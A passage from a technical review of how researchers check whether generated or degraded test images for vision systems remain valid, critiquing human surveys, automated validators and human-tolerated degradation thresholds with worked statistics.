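| Is the road preserved? | 100 | 7 | 98.9% |
| Are the vehicles preserved? | 25 | 1 | 100% |
| Are the pedestrians preserved? | 15 | 2 | 84.6% |

The road and the cars were nearly always intact, but the pedestrians had disappeared or become unrecognisable in 2 of 13 images. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 45%. A generator that follows edges would plausibly lose a pedestrian more easily than a car, because a pedestrian takes up fewer pixels. A question about the scene as a whole would probably have missed the lost pedestrians.

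In the test that followed, a segmentation network misclassified pedestrians 34 percentage points more often on the altered images than on the originals, which the paper interprets as a vulnerability of the network. If the generator had erased around 15% of the pedestrians, part of that increase would come from the network correctly finding nobody. A survey of 15 images can't separate these cases from real errors, but checking each labelled object would have.

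### One set of images, two validity rates

The *DILLEMA* tool also altered ImageNet photographs. The paper reports that 299 of 300 randomly sampled images (99.7%) were valid, meaning they had kept their label. In a sample of 100 images that the ResNet18 network had misclassified, people judged only 82.7% to be valid.

Such a gap is normal, because bad images are always over-represented among the images a classifier gets wrong. This is also why Sinvad's "failures" so often showed another digit. A tester who wants to know how far to trust reported failures should therefore survey people about the failures themselves. The *DILLEMA* paper does this and multiplies the tested networks' average error rate on generated images, 47.0%, by the survey result, 82.7%, to get a genuine failure rate of 38.9%.

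But selection can't explain a gap this wide. ResNet18 misclassified 53.3% of the generated images. If 17.3% of those were invalid, then at least 0.533 × 0.173, or about 9%, of all the images were invalid. A random sample of 300 should have contained about 28 invalid images, but people found one.

For the random sample, people judged whether each image still belonged to its original class. For the misclassified sample, they judged whether each image was valid and interpretable. An odd-looking bird can meet the first criterion and fail the second. If the difference in wording produced the gap, it changed the result by more than many of the differences between generators in these studies. A validity rate is hard to interpret without knowing what question people were asked.

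### Counting split votes

Studies also differ in what they do when judges disagree.

| Study | Judges per image | Needed for a verdict | Images without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella, house numbers | 2 | both | 134 of 500, dropped |
| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | both | stay in the total, so they count against validity |
| Baresi and colleagues, roads | about 22 on average | two thirds | 21 of 108, dropped |
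| *DILLEMA*, street images | 5 | four | 10 of 140 questions, dropped |

Riccio and Tonella's rule removed between 24% and 32% of each generator's house numbers. These were the images people were least certain about, so the remaining images look more valid than the full set. If a split vote counts against an image, the validity of Sinvad's house numbers falls from 90% to 67%. The 67% figure is the right one to compare with the 39% and 52% that Maryam and colleagues found for their own autoencoder on house numbers. Much of the apparent gap between the two studies comes from whether images with split votes are included in the total.

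It is unclear whether a split vote should count against an image. With two judges, one careless worker can split the vote on a valid image, and nobody can outvote them. But if validity means that people can confidently assign a label, disagreement between the two is some evidence of invalidity. Reporting the numbers of valid, invalid and split images separately is most informative.

Two judges also agree quite often by luck. Sinvad's 100 house numbers received 200 answers, and 160 of them, or 80%, named a digit. Two people who named a digit for a random 80% of the images would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. The real judges agreed on 74%. Fleiss' κ, a standard measure that *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* reports for its evaluators, expresses how far agreement exceeds luck:

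κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance-corrected agreement is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. For Sinvad's house numbers it is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19, and for all 500 house numbers it is about 0.33. Low values are common when nearly all the images belong to one group, so they don't show that the judges were careless. They do suggest that two votes are a weak basis for deciding whether a particular house number is valid. The averages for whole generators are more reliable because individual errors partly cancel out.

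### Rebuilding the picture in a real car

A survey can show what people think of an image, but not whether the system would make the same mistake in the real scene. Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding*. Their system answers questions about images of a car's interior, such as whether the driver is wearing a seat belt or where the luggage is. They rendered the interiors in 3D, so they knew the expected answers from how each scene was built, and they used a search to vary the scenes and find ones the system answered wrongly.

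They then randomly selected 53 scenes from both passed and failed tests and rebuilt them in a real vehicle. Three people of different builds played the driver, a doll played the baby, and the phones, cans and suitcases were real. The work took up to six hours. Three annotators who had not worked on the tool compared each photograph with its rendering and decided by majority that, in all 53 cases, the two showed the same scene.

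The system then answered the same questions about both versions three times each, and the most frequent answer counted. It was right on both or wrong on both for 89% of the features. The disagreements were concentrated in a few features, such as suitcases in the back partly hidden by the front seats, or a black seat belt on a black shirt. For driver features such as emotion and gender, the two versions disagreed in only about 2% of cases.

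This is the only one of these studies to compare failures on generated images with failures on real scenes, and the 89% agreement is encouraging. But that rate is for individual features, most of which were correct in both versions, and a test in this study fails if a single feature is wrong. With 12 features per scene and disagreements scattered at random, all 12 would agree in only about a quarter of scenes (0.89¹² ≈ 0.25). The real share is probably higher because the disagreements cluster around luggage and belts, but a tester can't work out from the feature rate how many failed scenes would also fail in the car.

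It is also unclear what the expected answer for the belt image should have been. The renderer had put a belt on the driver, so "belt on" was true of the scene. But a black belt may not have been visible against a black shirt, and the annotators judged only whether the two images showed the same scenario. Making the renderings look more like photographs from the car raised the agreement by 2.6%. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that details a real camera fails to show may have become undetectable in the altered rendering as well. If so, a more realistic image matches the camera's view better but gives less reason to require the answer "belt on".

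### Fog, glare and obstacles

There is little evidence on how people see generated hazards that hide objects, such as fog. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) surveyed 22 people without specialist training. They looked at 20 street scenes with fog added by the paper's own method and by that of an earlier dataset, and chose which looked more real without knowing the source. The paper offers the result as a supporting indicator of realism. The participants did not say whether they could still see the labelled cars, cyclists and pedestrians, so the survey does not show which labels were still fair.

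Ruck and colleagues did check whether the contents of a scene were preserved when weather was added, but their judges were AI models and could pass a foggy picture even if a pedestrian had disappeared from it. None of the studies in this section asked people about glare, and the closest any of them came to testing obstacles was the hidden suitcases in the car.

Side-by-side comparison, which both Ruck and colleagues and the road survey used, would be a poor design for fog in any case. Someone who has just seen the clear photograph knows that a person is standing on the far pavement and will recognise them in a smudge that other viewers couldn't identify. A detector gets only the foggy picture. To learn whether the inherited label is fair, researchers would have to show people that picture alone, point to the place and ask what is there, with "cannot tell" among the answers. They would also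 need foggy pictures of the same street without a pedestrian, to measure how often people report one because they expect pedestrians on a pavement.

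## How well can software judge validity in place of people?

Riccio and Tonella needed 220 people to judge 1,080 images, and a generator can make that many again for every new version of the system under test. A *validator* is a program that, in place of human judges, takes an image and returns "valid" or "invalid", usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. Some scores measure similarity to the training data, and others similarity to the seed image. Developers have also asked language models to judge validity and trained classifiers on human judgments.

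### Redrawing the image

Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that contain a variational autoencoder, the type of network that Sinvad uses to compress a picture and redraw it. The autoencoder is trained on the same pictures as the system under test, so it redraws similar pictures well. It usually redraws unfamiliar pictures less accurately, so the error can serve as a measure of invalidity.

Dola's validator, DAIV, has a decoder that outputs a mean and a variance for every pixel. Its score, the reconstruction fidelity, falls when the decoder's copy of the image is inaccurate or the variance is large. To set the threshold, the tester needs an *anomaly set* of pictures that certainly don't belong to the task. For handwritten digits, this was a set of clothing pictures. The tester scores the ordinary pictures and the anomalies, tries many thresholds, and keeps the one that best separates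 the two. DAIV rejects any generated image that scores below this threshold.

SelfOracle, which its developers built for self-driving cars, needs no anomalies. It measures the autoencoder's error on each training picture and fits a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to those errors. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate r, and the threshold t is the error for which

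P(error > t) = r

under the fitted curve. Riccio and Tonella chose r = 0.01%, so SelfOracle should reject about one ordinary picture in 10,000.

### An accuracy of 78%

They then compared both validators with the people in their survey, leaving out images on which the two judges disagreed. *Accuracy*, the share of images on which the software and the people gave the same verdict, averaged 78% over the two validators and three datasets. The paper describes this as a good match.

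The published counts are less encouraging. Across all generators and datasets, people accepted 819 of 914 images. The last column below shows what a program would score if it accepted every image.

| | DAIV | SelfOracle | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid images accepted | 603 | 712 | 819 |
| Valid images rejected (false rejects) | 216 | 107 | 0 |
| Invalid images accepted (false accepts) | 55 | 66 | 95 |
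| Invalid images rejected | 40 | 29 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 81% | 90% |

The do-nothing program beats both validators, even after averaging over generators and datasets as the paper does (88% against 78%). A tester probably cares more about the images that remain after filtering. Filtering with either validator raised the share of valid images from 90% to 92%, but DAIV discarded 26% of the valid images and SelfOracle 13%.

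The ImageNet pizza images show how a validator can have high accuracy without catching any invalid images. The judges agreed on 70 of the 80 images, rating 64 valid and 6 invalid. Both validators accepted all 70, so their accuracy for each generator was just the share of these images that were valid: 90% for DeepXplore, 100% for DLFuzz, 60% for Sinvad and 100% for Feature Perturbations. The average is 87.5%, which the paper reports as 87%.

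A fairer figure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of valid images accepted and the share of invalid images rejected. For the pizzas it is (64/64 + 0/6) / 2 = 50%, the same as random guessing. Over all 914 images it is 58% for DAIV and 59% for SelfOracle. SelfOracle's 29 correct rejections show little ability to tell valid images from invalid ones. All of them were black-and-white house numbers from DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 images in that group, including 46 that people could read.

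### Why resemblance to the training data misleads

A picture can be unfamiliar and still easy to recognise. Every handwritten digit in the training set has a pure black background, and DLFuzz's noise turns the background slightly grey. People accepted all 99 DLFuzz digits on which they agreed, but DAIV rejected 59. SelfOracle accepted all 99, but like DAIV it rejected most of the readable digits from DeepXplore, which changes the pixels more than DLFuzz does.

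The opposite error is to accept a meaningless picture because its details are familiar. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that an autoencoder trained on them learns to reproduce the edges and textures of almost anything, including Sinvad's incoherent patchworks. Using photographs of celebrities' faces as an anomaly set didn't help, because DAIV's autoencoder also reproduced many of the faces well, so no threshold separated them from ImageNet's photographs.

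DAIV made both errors on DeepXplore's handwritten digits. It accepted all 18 that people had rejected and rejected 65 of the 75 that people had accepted. The unreadable digits may have passed because DeepXplore had whitened them, and the decoder can reconstruct a nearly blank picture with little error.

Validators may misjudge images that test hazards such as fog. A validator trained only on clear weather may reject foggy images. One trained on fog as well may accept a white-out as readily as a light mist, because a white-out, like fog, leaves the image nearly blank.

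### Distance from ordinary images

Comparing pictures by their features, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an image, could in principle bring a validator closer to their content. DeepSVDD trains a network φ so that the features of ordinary pictures lie close to a centre c. Its score is the distance

d(x) = ‖φ(x) − c‖

and image x is valid if d(x) is no larger than the radius of a sphere around c. In the standard setting, up to 10% of the training pictures may fall outside the sphere. DeepKNN, a related method, has no single centre. It measures the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training pictures, and its threshold is the distance at which 95% of ordinary test pictures pass.

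Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared these two methods with DAIV and with PixelCNN++, which estimates how probable each pixel is given the pixels before it. They altered 100 handwritten digits and 100 photographs taken from a moving car in five ways each. Volunteers judged the altered images, and a third person decided when two disagreed. For the driving pictures, they judged whether the image could come from real driving and showed the road clearly. The last row below is calculated from the volunteers' judgments.

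| Validator | Accuracy, digits | Accuracy, driving |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | 49% | 62% |
| DAIV | 51% | 60% |
| DeepSVDD | 69% | 77% |
| DeepKNN | 72% | 72% |
| Accept everything | 84% | 75% |

Only DeepSVDD on driving pictures did better than accepting every picture, and only by two points. DeepSVDD's main failure was on Sinvad's driving pictures, which were so blurred that people rejected all 100. DeepSVDD and DAIV accepted all 100, and DeepKNN accepted 99. PixelCNN++ rejected 75 of them, but it also rejected all 100 of the slightly noisy driving pictures from DLFuzz, which people found acceptable.

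Zhang and colleagues also put validators inside the generators, adding the validator's score to the quantity that the search maximises and keeping only images that passed. The share of images that people accepted rose by between 2 and 10 percentage points in four of eight combinations and stayed the same in the other four. This improvement needs few extra resources, but passing the validator still did not ensure that people would accept an image. People rejected 17% of the digits that DeepXplore had covered with small black rectangles, even though all of them had passed DAIV.

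### Asking a language model

A language model that accepts images can judge an image against a written definition of validity. In *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues gave each model a description of what counts as valid for the dataset, followed by the image, and asked for a yes-or-no verdict. A short program converted the reply to "valid" or "invalid". The method required no threshold or training. Adding labelled examples to the prompt made the results worse, because the models repeated the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

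Of the three models tested, LLaVA, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.1 performed best overall, but it did badly on the noisy DLFuzz digits. People accepted all 99 of these digits as valid, while GPT-5.1 accepted only 26% of them, so the rest were false rejects. Perhaps the model treated the noise as a sign that the picture was not a proper handwritten digit, whereas people just read the number.

### Learning from human verdicts

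Maryam and colleagues instead trained a validator on people's answers. Their tool, DeepNaqqal, starts from VGG16, a network that already classifies ordinary photographs. They replaced its output layer with one that has two outputs, valid and invalid, and trained only the new layers, so a few hundred labelled images were enough.

The digits and house numbers came with verdicts from Riccio and Tonella's survey. For ImageNet, 80 images were too few, so they generated 480 new ones and had 96 people judge them, with two people per image. They trained on 70% of the images and tested on the rest. Invalid images were scarce, so they made slightly rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of the training images for any generator with fewer than 100 valid or 100 invalid images. They kept a copy only if the classifier under test still got it wrong, because those are the images a tester would need to check.

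The table gives each validator's accuracy on the test images. For digits and house numbers, the last row is calculated from the survey counts. For ImageNet, it is estimated from the results for each generator, in which DAIV again seems to have accepted nearly every image.

| Validator | Handwritten digits | House numbers | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
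| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| Accept everything | 96.0% | 80.9% | about 95% |

DeepNaqqal is clearly the best of the seven, and none of the others beats accepting every image as valid on any dataset. But DeepNaqqal beats that baseline by only two points on digits, five on house numbers and perhaps one on ImageNet. The digits included only 19 invalid images, about six of them in the test set, so its 98% score on digits is weak evidence of how well it finds them.

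A tester who adopts a new generator has no human verdicts on its images yet. In an experiment that imitated this situation, DeepNaqqal was trained on the images of all generators except one and tested on the images of that one. Its average accuracy was 96.0% for digits and 81.9% for house numbers, compared with 95.9% and 80.9% for accepting every image. DeepNaqqal could still detect some invalid images from a generator it had not seen. On DeepJanus's house numbers, where 30 of 76 images were invalid, its accuracy was 74%, so it must have caught at least 10 of the 30.

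The paper also reports that DeepNaqqal needs few labels, because its accuracy on digits fell only to 96.7% when it was trained on a tenth of the data. But a tenth of that data is about 33 images, of which one or two would be invalid, and accepting every image would give almost exactly the same accuracy. A test on equal numbers of valid and invalid images would persuade me more.

All of these figures also exclude the images on which the two judges disagreed, but in practice a validator has to assess those too.

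### Comparing the image with its seed

Ghobari's tool, HiL-TV, uses information that the other validators ignore, because it looks at the seed image as well. Ghobari and colleagues compute 13 measures of how similar the two pictures are. Some compare pixels. Others compare features, such as cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists of numbers that a pretrained network computes from the pictures. A simple classifier takes the 13 measures and outputs "valid" or "invalid" with a level of confidence. People and software then share the work:

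1. People label a small part of the image pairs, for example 10%, and the classifier trains on them.
2. The classifier judges the remaining pairs, and the tool keeps every verdict whose confidence reaches a limit chosen by the tester.
3. A person labels a random batch of the pairs that are still undecided.
4. The classifier trains again on everything decided so far, and the process returns to step 2 until no pairs are left.

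The industrial test used SmartInside's power-grid photographs. The company had made nine versions of each of 847 photographs, with light, moderate or heavy rain, fog or snow. Two labellers rejected versions with distortions, missing parts or invented objects. Company experts then checked whether each remaining version still showed any defect in the original, such as a cracked insulator, and had not gained a new one. The labellers agreed on 6,493 pairs of original and altered photographs, of which 54% were valid. Software that accepted every pair would score 54%, so this test is much harder than the digit test.

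HiL-TV's accuracy averaged 97% across this dataset and a public one, with people labelling 25%, 50% or 75% of the pairs. The public dataset contained small CIFAR-10 photographs with changes such as frost or lower contrast. Its pairs counted as valid if people still gave the altered picture its original label.

A separate experiment tested how little human labelling is enough. Its accuracy figures include the pairs that people labelled, which count as correct by definition. The last column below gives the accuracy without those pairs.

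| Dataset | Share labelled by people | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on pairs left to the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid | 19.5% | 96% | 95% |
| Power grid | 43.0% | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 48.8% | 96% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.1% | 99% | 94% |

The power-grid result is the strongest evidence for any validator here. On CIFAR-10, a tester who wants 99% accuracy still has to label most of the images.

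Ghobari and colleagues also calculated how strongly each measure correlated with validity, on a scale from −1 to 1. On the power-grid pictures, cosine similarity had the highest correlation, 0.78, followed by visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the seed's information survives, at 0.70. These two measures largely duplicate each other, with a correlation above 0.9 between them. The autoencoder's reconstruction error had a correlation of only 0.02, so it was nearly useless on these pictures of fog, rain and snow. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder's design needed adapting to the dataset. On CIFAR-10, cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.01, and no measure had one stronger than 0.28 in either direction. A tester therefore can't reuse a threshold, or even a choice of measure, on another dataset without labelling some new images.

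### Language models after GPT-5.1

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested later models on multiple-choice questions about AI-generated images. On questions about what the images showed, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 87%, and the best of five human experts scored 81%. On questions about image quality, including distortions, the three models scored between 48% and 60%, below the best expert's 66%. Stronger models have appeared since. The questions did not ask whether images were valid, but the results suggest that a model is better at recognising the content of a test image than at spotting damage to it.

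For every question, Zhao and colleagues recorded both what the image showed and what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted it to show. Across 23 models, accuracy was about 10 points lower when the two differed. When a model was wrong on such an image, it chose the intended content 89% of the time, although it had never seen the prompt. That figure is partly a result of the question format, because more than a third of the questions were yes-or-no, which leaves the intended answer as the only wrong one. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the mismatched images may simply be harder. Still, the result matters especially for inherited labels, because a judge that leans towards what a scene ought to contain is poorly suited to noticing that a generator has erased a pedestrian.

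Riccio and Tonella point out that their validators never check whether the seed's label is still true, and DeepNaqqal doesn't either. *VLTest* (Duan, Lin and Yang, 2026) tests models that answer questions about images by altering the image, the question or both. Its judge, the language model Llama-4-Maverick, does check whether the label still holds. It receives the seed with its correct answer and the altered version, then decides whether the answer is preserved or changed, whether the input is invalid, or whether to abstain. It doesn't see the tested model's answer until a separate second step.

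Of 148,314 answers that differed from the seed's, the judge confirmed 81.7% as failures. In 14.8% of cases, it found that the correct answer had changed, so the tested model might have been right. Graduate students who didn't know the judge's verdicts agreed with 89% to 95% of the confirmed failures. Llama-4-Maverick is older than GPT-5.1, so much of its success probably came from having an easier question, with a known answer to compare against instead of only a definition.

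### One pedestrian in a street

None of these validators checks whether a particular object in a scene is still visible. Most give one verdict for the whole image, but the parked car and the pedestrian in thick fog need separate verdicts. Baresi and colleagues' automatic check did cover one specific part of the scene, the road, but a road is much larger than a distant pedestrian.

The similarity measures show how much the size matters. One of HiL-TV's 13 measures is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which Ghobari (2024), in *An Active Learning Approach for Automated Validation of Image-based Test Inputs*, defines for pictures with brightness values from 0 to 255 as

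PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two pictures. A value above 30 decibels generally counts as good quality. Suppose a thin haze brightens every pixel by 50 but hides nothing. The MSE is 2,500 and the PSNR is about 14, which is poor. Now suppose a generator erases a pedestrian who covers 0.1% of the picture, changing those pixels by 100 each. The MSE is 0.001 × 100² = 10 and the PSNR is about 38, which is excellent. A classifier that combines 13 measures will do better than this one alone, but most of them also summarise the whole picture.

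A language model can at least answer a question about one object. If it is also given the seed, as Duan's judge is, it has the same unfair advantage as a person who compares the two pictures side by side. If it is given only the foggy picture, it has to abstain when the picture doesn't show enough to answer. The *VB* benchmark (2026) tests whether models distinguish "visible" from "present" and whether they abstain when a human viewer could not answer from the photograph.

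The wording of the question affects the result. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See* (2026) simulated fog with visibility from 250 m down to about 2 m and gave models the option to abstain. Abstentions rose in step with the loss of accuracy when that option named the reason. One model abstained too late when the option was a plain "I don't know".

A perfect record of which objects are visible would not be enough to judge every test. *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tried to predict from visibility annotations alone whether a driving question could be answered. A lenient rule succeeded on 37% of matched pairs of cases and a stricter one on 44%. The rules often failed because the answer could also depend on earlier frames, other cameras or the map.

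## How much may an image be degraded before the original answer stops being fair?

A tester can add any amount of fog, blur or noise to a photograph, but the original label, such as "person", is a fair expected output only up to some limit. Asking people to judge every degraded picture is expensive, and software that might do it instead is unreliable. A cheaper approach is to measure once, on a sample of pictures, how much degradation people tolerate, and to require the system to match the original labels up to that amount.

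Hu, Salay and colleagues proposed this approach in 2020 in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, using software measures of image quality in place of people. The same group then tested about 2,000 people for *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* and stated the rule in its present form: if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's. The *human-tolerated range* extends up to the amount of change at which people's performance measurably drops. The rule is a minimum requirement, so a failure inside this range counts against the system, but the rule does not specify what to expect outside it.

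### Measuring the change

The strength setting of a filter is a poor measure of degradation. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount may wash them out. The group therefore measures the change in the picture itself. For an original image x and an altered version x′, the *visual change* is

Δv(x, x′) = 0, if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture

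Δv(x, x′) = 1 − VIF(x, x′), otherwise

Visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much information a viewer can extract from the altered image, as a fraction of what the viewer could extract from the original. A separate measure, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, determines whether the change is visible.

To calculate VIF, software splits the picture into components of different sizes and orientations. It treats the degradation as a weakening of each component plus random noise, and human vision as a further source of noise. For a single component, this gives

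VIF = log(1 + g²S / (V + N)) / log(1 + S / N)

where S is the strength of the component in the original, g is the factor by which the degradation weakens it, V is the noise that the degradation adds, and N is the noise in human vision. Suppose S is 15 times N, and a haze cuts the contrast to 45% without adding noise. Then g² is about 0.2, the numerator is log 4 and the denominator is log 16, so VIF is 0.5 and the visual change is also 0.5. A filter that raises the contrast has g above 1, which pushes VIF above 1, and the definition treats that as no change. For a whole picture, the software adds up the information in all the components before it divides.

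This model suits noise, blur and loss of contrast, but not geometric changes. Using a different similarity measure, Wotawa and colleagues got a score of 0.00 for a geometric change, even though their detector then made only one classification error, mistaking a car for a boat. The model also fits poorly when an obstacle covers part of the scene, because the obstacle has its own edges and textures.

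### Two requirements

The group derives two requirements from the rule. *Correctness preservation* concerns accuracy:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t_c must be at least the accuracy on the originals

For object detection or segmentation, the tester would use the normal score for that task instead of accuracy. *Prediction preservation* compares the system's outputs on altered images with its own outputs on the originals:

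the share of unchanged outputs on images with Δv ≤ t_p must be at least the share on barely altered images

The thresholds t_c and t_p come from the experiment with people. Only correctness preservation needs ground truth. Prediction preservation is a metamorphic relation with an upper limit on the change, so testers can check it on unlabelled photographs.

A small example in the paper shows how the correctness and prediction requirements can disagree. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, correctly labelled one of three photographs and two of six versions of them with altered brightness. Its accuracy was one third both times, so it met the correctness requirement. It kept its original output on all three of the least altered versions but on only five of the six overall, so it failed the prediction requirement.

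A classifier that is wrong two times out of three can therefore pass the correctness check if it gets no worse. A program that answers "not car" to everything would pass both checks. These checks are useful only together with an ordinary accuracy test.

### Finding the thresholds

The researchers used 26,000 ImageNet photographs, half of which showed cars. They applied eight transformations: changes to the colour channels, contrast, defocus blur, brightness, frost, random colour changes (colour jitter), JPEG compression and noise. For each transformation they made 1,000 pairs of an original and an altered image, and five people on Mechanical Turk judged each image, which gave 80,000 judgements. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern to limit further processing in the brain, and the viewer had to choose "car" or "not car". Nobody saw two versions of the same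 photograph.

The researchers needed judgements of the originals because people who get only a glimpse make mistakes even on clear photographs. They then found t_c for each transformation as follows:

1. They calculated the visual change for every pair and sorted the pairs into intervals of equal width between 0 and 1.
2. They calculated people's accuracy in each interval and smoothed the resulting curve.
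3. They compared each interval with people's accuracy on the originals, using a one-sided binomial test.
4. They took as the threshold the point at which accuracy first dropped significantly.

They found t_p the same way, from the share of unchanged answers, using the 5% least altered pairs as the baseline. They repeated the experiment with four of the transformations on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much smaller.

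| Transformation | ImageNet, t_c | ImageNet, t_p | CIFAR-10, t_c | CIFAR-10, t_p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour channels | 0.82 | 0.67 | | |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | | |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | | |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | | |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

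When frost is added to ImageNet photographs, a system's accuracy should not drop as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, and its outputs should stay as stable as they are on barely altered pictures as long as the change is at most 0.91.

Most of the ImageNet thresholds are surprisingly high. People could still pick out cars after defocus blur had removed nearly all of the information that VIF measures, presumably because a large blurred car keeps its outline. The threshold for colour jitter is only 0.48. The same amount of visual change can therefore be harmless for one transformation and too much for another, so each transformation needs its own experiment. However, the two thresholds for colour jitter are equal, as are those for brightness, noise and JPEG compression. If the filter seldom produced stronger changes, the 0.48 may partly reflect a lack of data beyond that point.

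The thresholds also depend on how much data the researchers collected. Suppose people are right about 95% of the originals and 250 judgements fall into an interval. The statistical test then detects a drop only when accuracy falls below about 92.7%. With 2,500 judgements, it would detect a drop to about 94.3%, so the degradation threshold would probably be lower. A larger experiment on people would therefore tend to make the system's test easier.

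Forcing viewers to choose makes small drops in accuracy even harder to detect, because those who can't tell what the picture shows still guess right about half the time. If a fraction q of viewers guess and the others are right 95% of the time, accuracy falls by only 0.45q. In the example with 250 judgements, about 5% of viewers could be guessing before the test detected a drop. If "cannot tell" had been an option, the researchers could have counted these viewers directly.

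Each threshold describes an average over many photographs, so an image inside the range can still be unreadable. Frost at 0.80 may cover the whole car in one picture and only the sky in another. If a system fails on the first picture, the tester can't call it a fault just because the visual change was below 0.84. The rule does make it reasonable to compare the system's rates with people's, since people faced the same mixture of easy and unreadable pictures.

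### Checking a classifier against the thresholds

The paper works through the check for ResNet50 and noise. The researchers sampled 200 batches of 50 photographs from ImageNet and added noise with a visual change of at most 0.91. ResNet50's accuracy was 0.9953 on the originals and 0.9908 on the noisy versions, a difference of 0.0045 with a standard deviation of 0.0061. To be 95% confident that accuracy has not dropped, they require

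difference + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

Here the left side is 0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 = 0.0145, so ResNet50 fails. For prediction preservation, the left side is 0.0011 + 1.645 × 0.0045 = 0.0085, and ResNet50 fails again.

None of the 13 classifiers in the study passed with 95% confidence. The researchers say this is unsurprising, because nobody had trained the classifiers on the full range of degradation that humans tolerate. But the check was also so strict that ResNet50, with a standard deviation of 0.0061, would have needed an accuracy of 0.9953 + 0.0100 = 1.0053 on the noisy pictures, which is more than 100%. A test that used more images, or tolerated a drop in accuracy of, say, half a percentage point, would better separate good classifiers from bad ones.

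On CIFAR-10, the failures were too large for errors in the validity check to explain. One classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when contrast changed within the range people tolerate.

The checks also changed the ranking of the classifiers. The classifier that came first of seven under JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C was fifth on correctness preservation. The usual benchmarks, ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, apply each transformation at five preset strengths. For brightness, some of these strengths go beyond the range humans tolerate, while for frost, noise and defocus blur on ImageNet, even the strongest does not reach the limit of that range.

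### Comparing people and networks at every level of change

Testers can compare the whole curve of people's performance with the system's instead of using a threshold. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) did this for 14 kinds of degradation and 21 networks in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*. They showed images to 7,718 people for the same 200 milliseconds, but had them choose among 16 categories. A guess is right only about 6% of the time with that many options, so accuracy drops much more clearly when people can't recognise the object.

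Shen and colleagues drew filter settings at random and plotted accuracy against visual change. Their test pictures covered far more of the scale from 0 to 1 than ImageNet-C does. For motion blur, the coverage was 97% against 33%. The area under a curve gives the average accuracy over all levels of change, and two scores compare the network's curve with the human one:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

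MRSI = (area by which the network leads) / (area under the network's curve)

HMRI stands for *human-relative model robustness index* and MRSI for *model robustness superiority index*. Suppose people's accuracy is 0.9 for visual changes up to 0.8 and 0.3 for changes from 0.8 to 1, while a network's accuracy is 0.8 and 0.5 over the same two ranges. The area under the human curve is 0.78 and the area under the network's is 0.74. The area between the curves is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 where people are more accurate and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 where the network is. This gives an HMRI of about 0.90 and an MRSI of about 0.05. A single average would not show that the network is more accurate on the most heavily changed images.

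No network reached an HMRI of 1 on accuracy for noise, which would mean matching people at every noise level, although the three best networks overtook people above a visual change of about 0.85. The gap between networks and people was widest for blur. Part of the gap came from training. After Shen and colleagues retrained an ordinary ResNet50 on about 12,000 degraded pictures, its HMRI for frost rose from 0.52 to 0.69.

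They also calculated both scores for prediction consistency, and every network beat people on that measure when the change was small. I wouldn't read much into this. A network always gives the same answer to the same picture, so its consistency starts at 100%. No participant saw two versions of a photograph, so the human figure comes from comparing different people's answers, and people sometimes disagree even about a clear picture. The thresholds for prediction preservation have the same problem.

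People reacted similarly to four kinds of noise, and also to five kinds of blur, so testers could run the human experiment for one kind of noise and reuse the result for the other three. The kinds of noise were not equivalent for the networks, most of which did better with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise, although people's results for the two were indistinguishable.

### Are people the right ceiling?

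If a network can outperform people on very noisy pictures, those pictures still contain usable information, and setting the limit by human performance means excusing failures that a better system would avoid. The evidence for this has grown since 2024. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) observed in *LAION-C* that networks now train on huge collections of web images, which already include blur, noise and compression. They therefore invented six distortions that rarely occur on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers.

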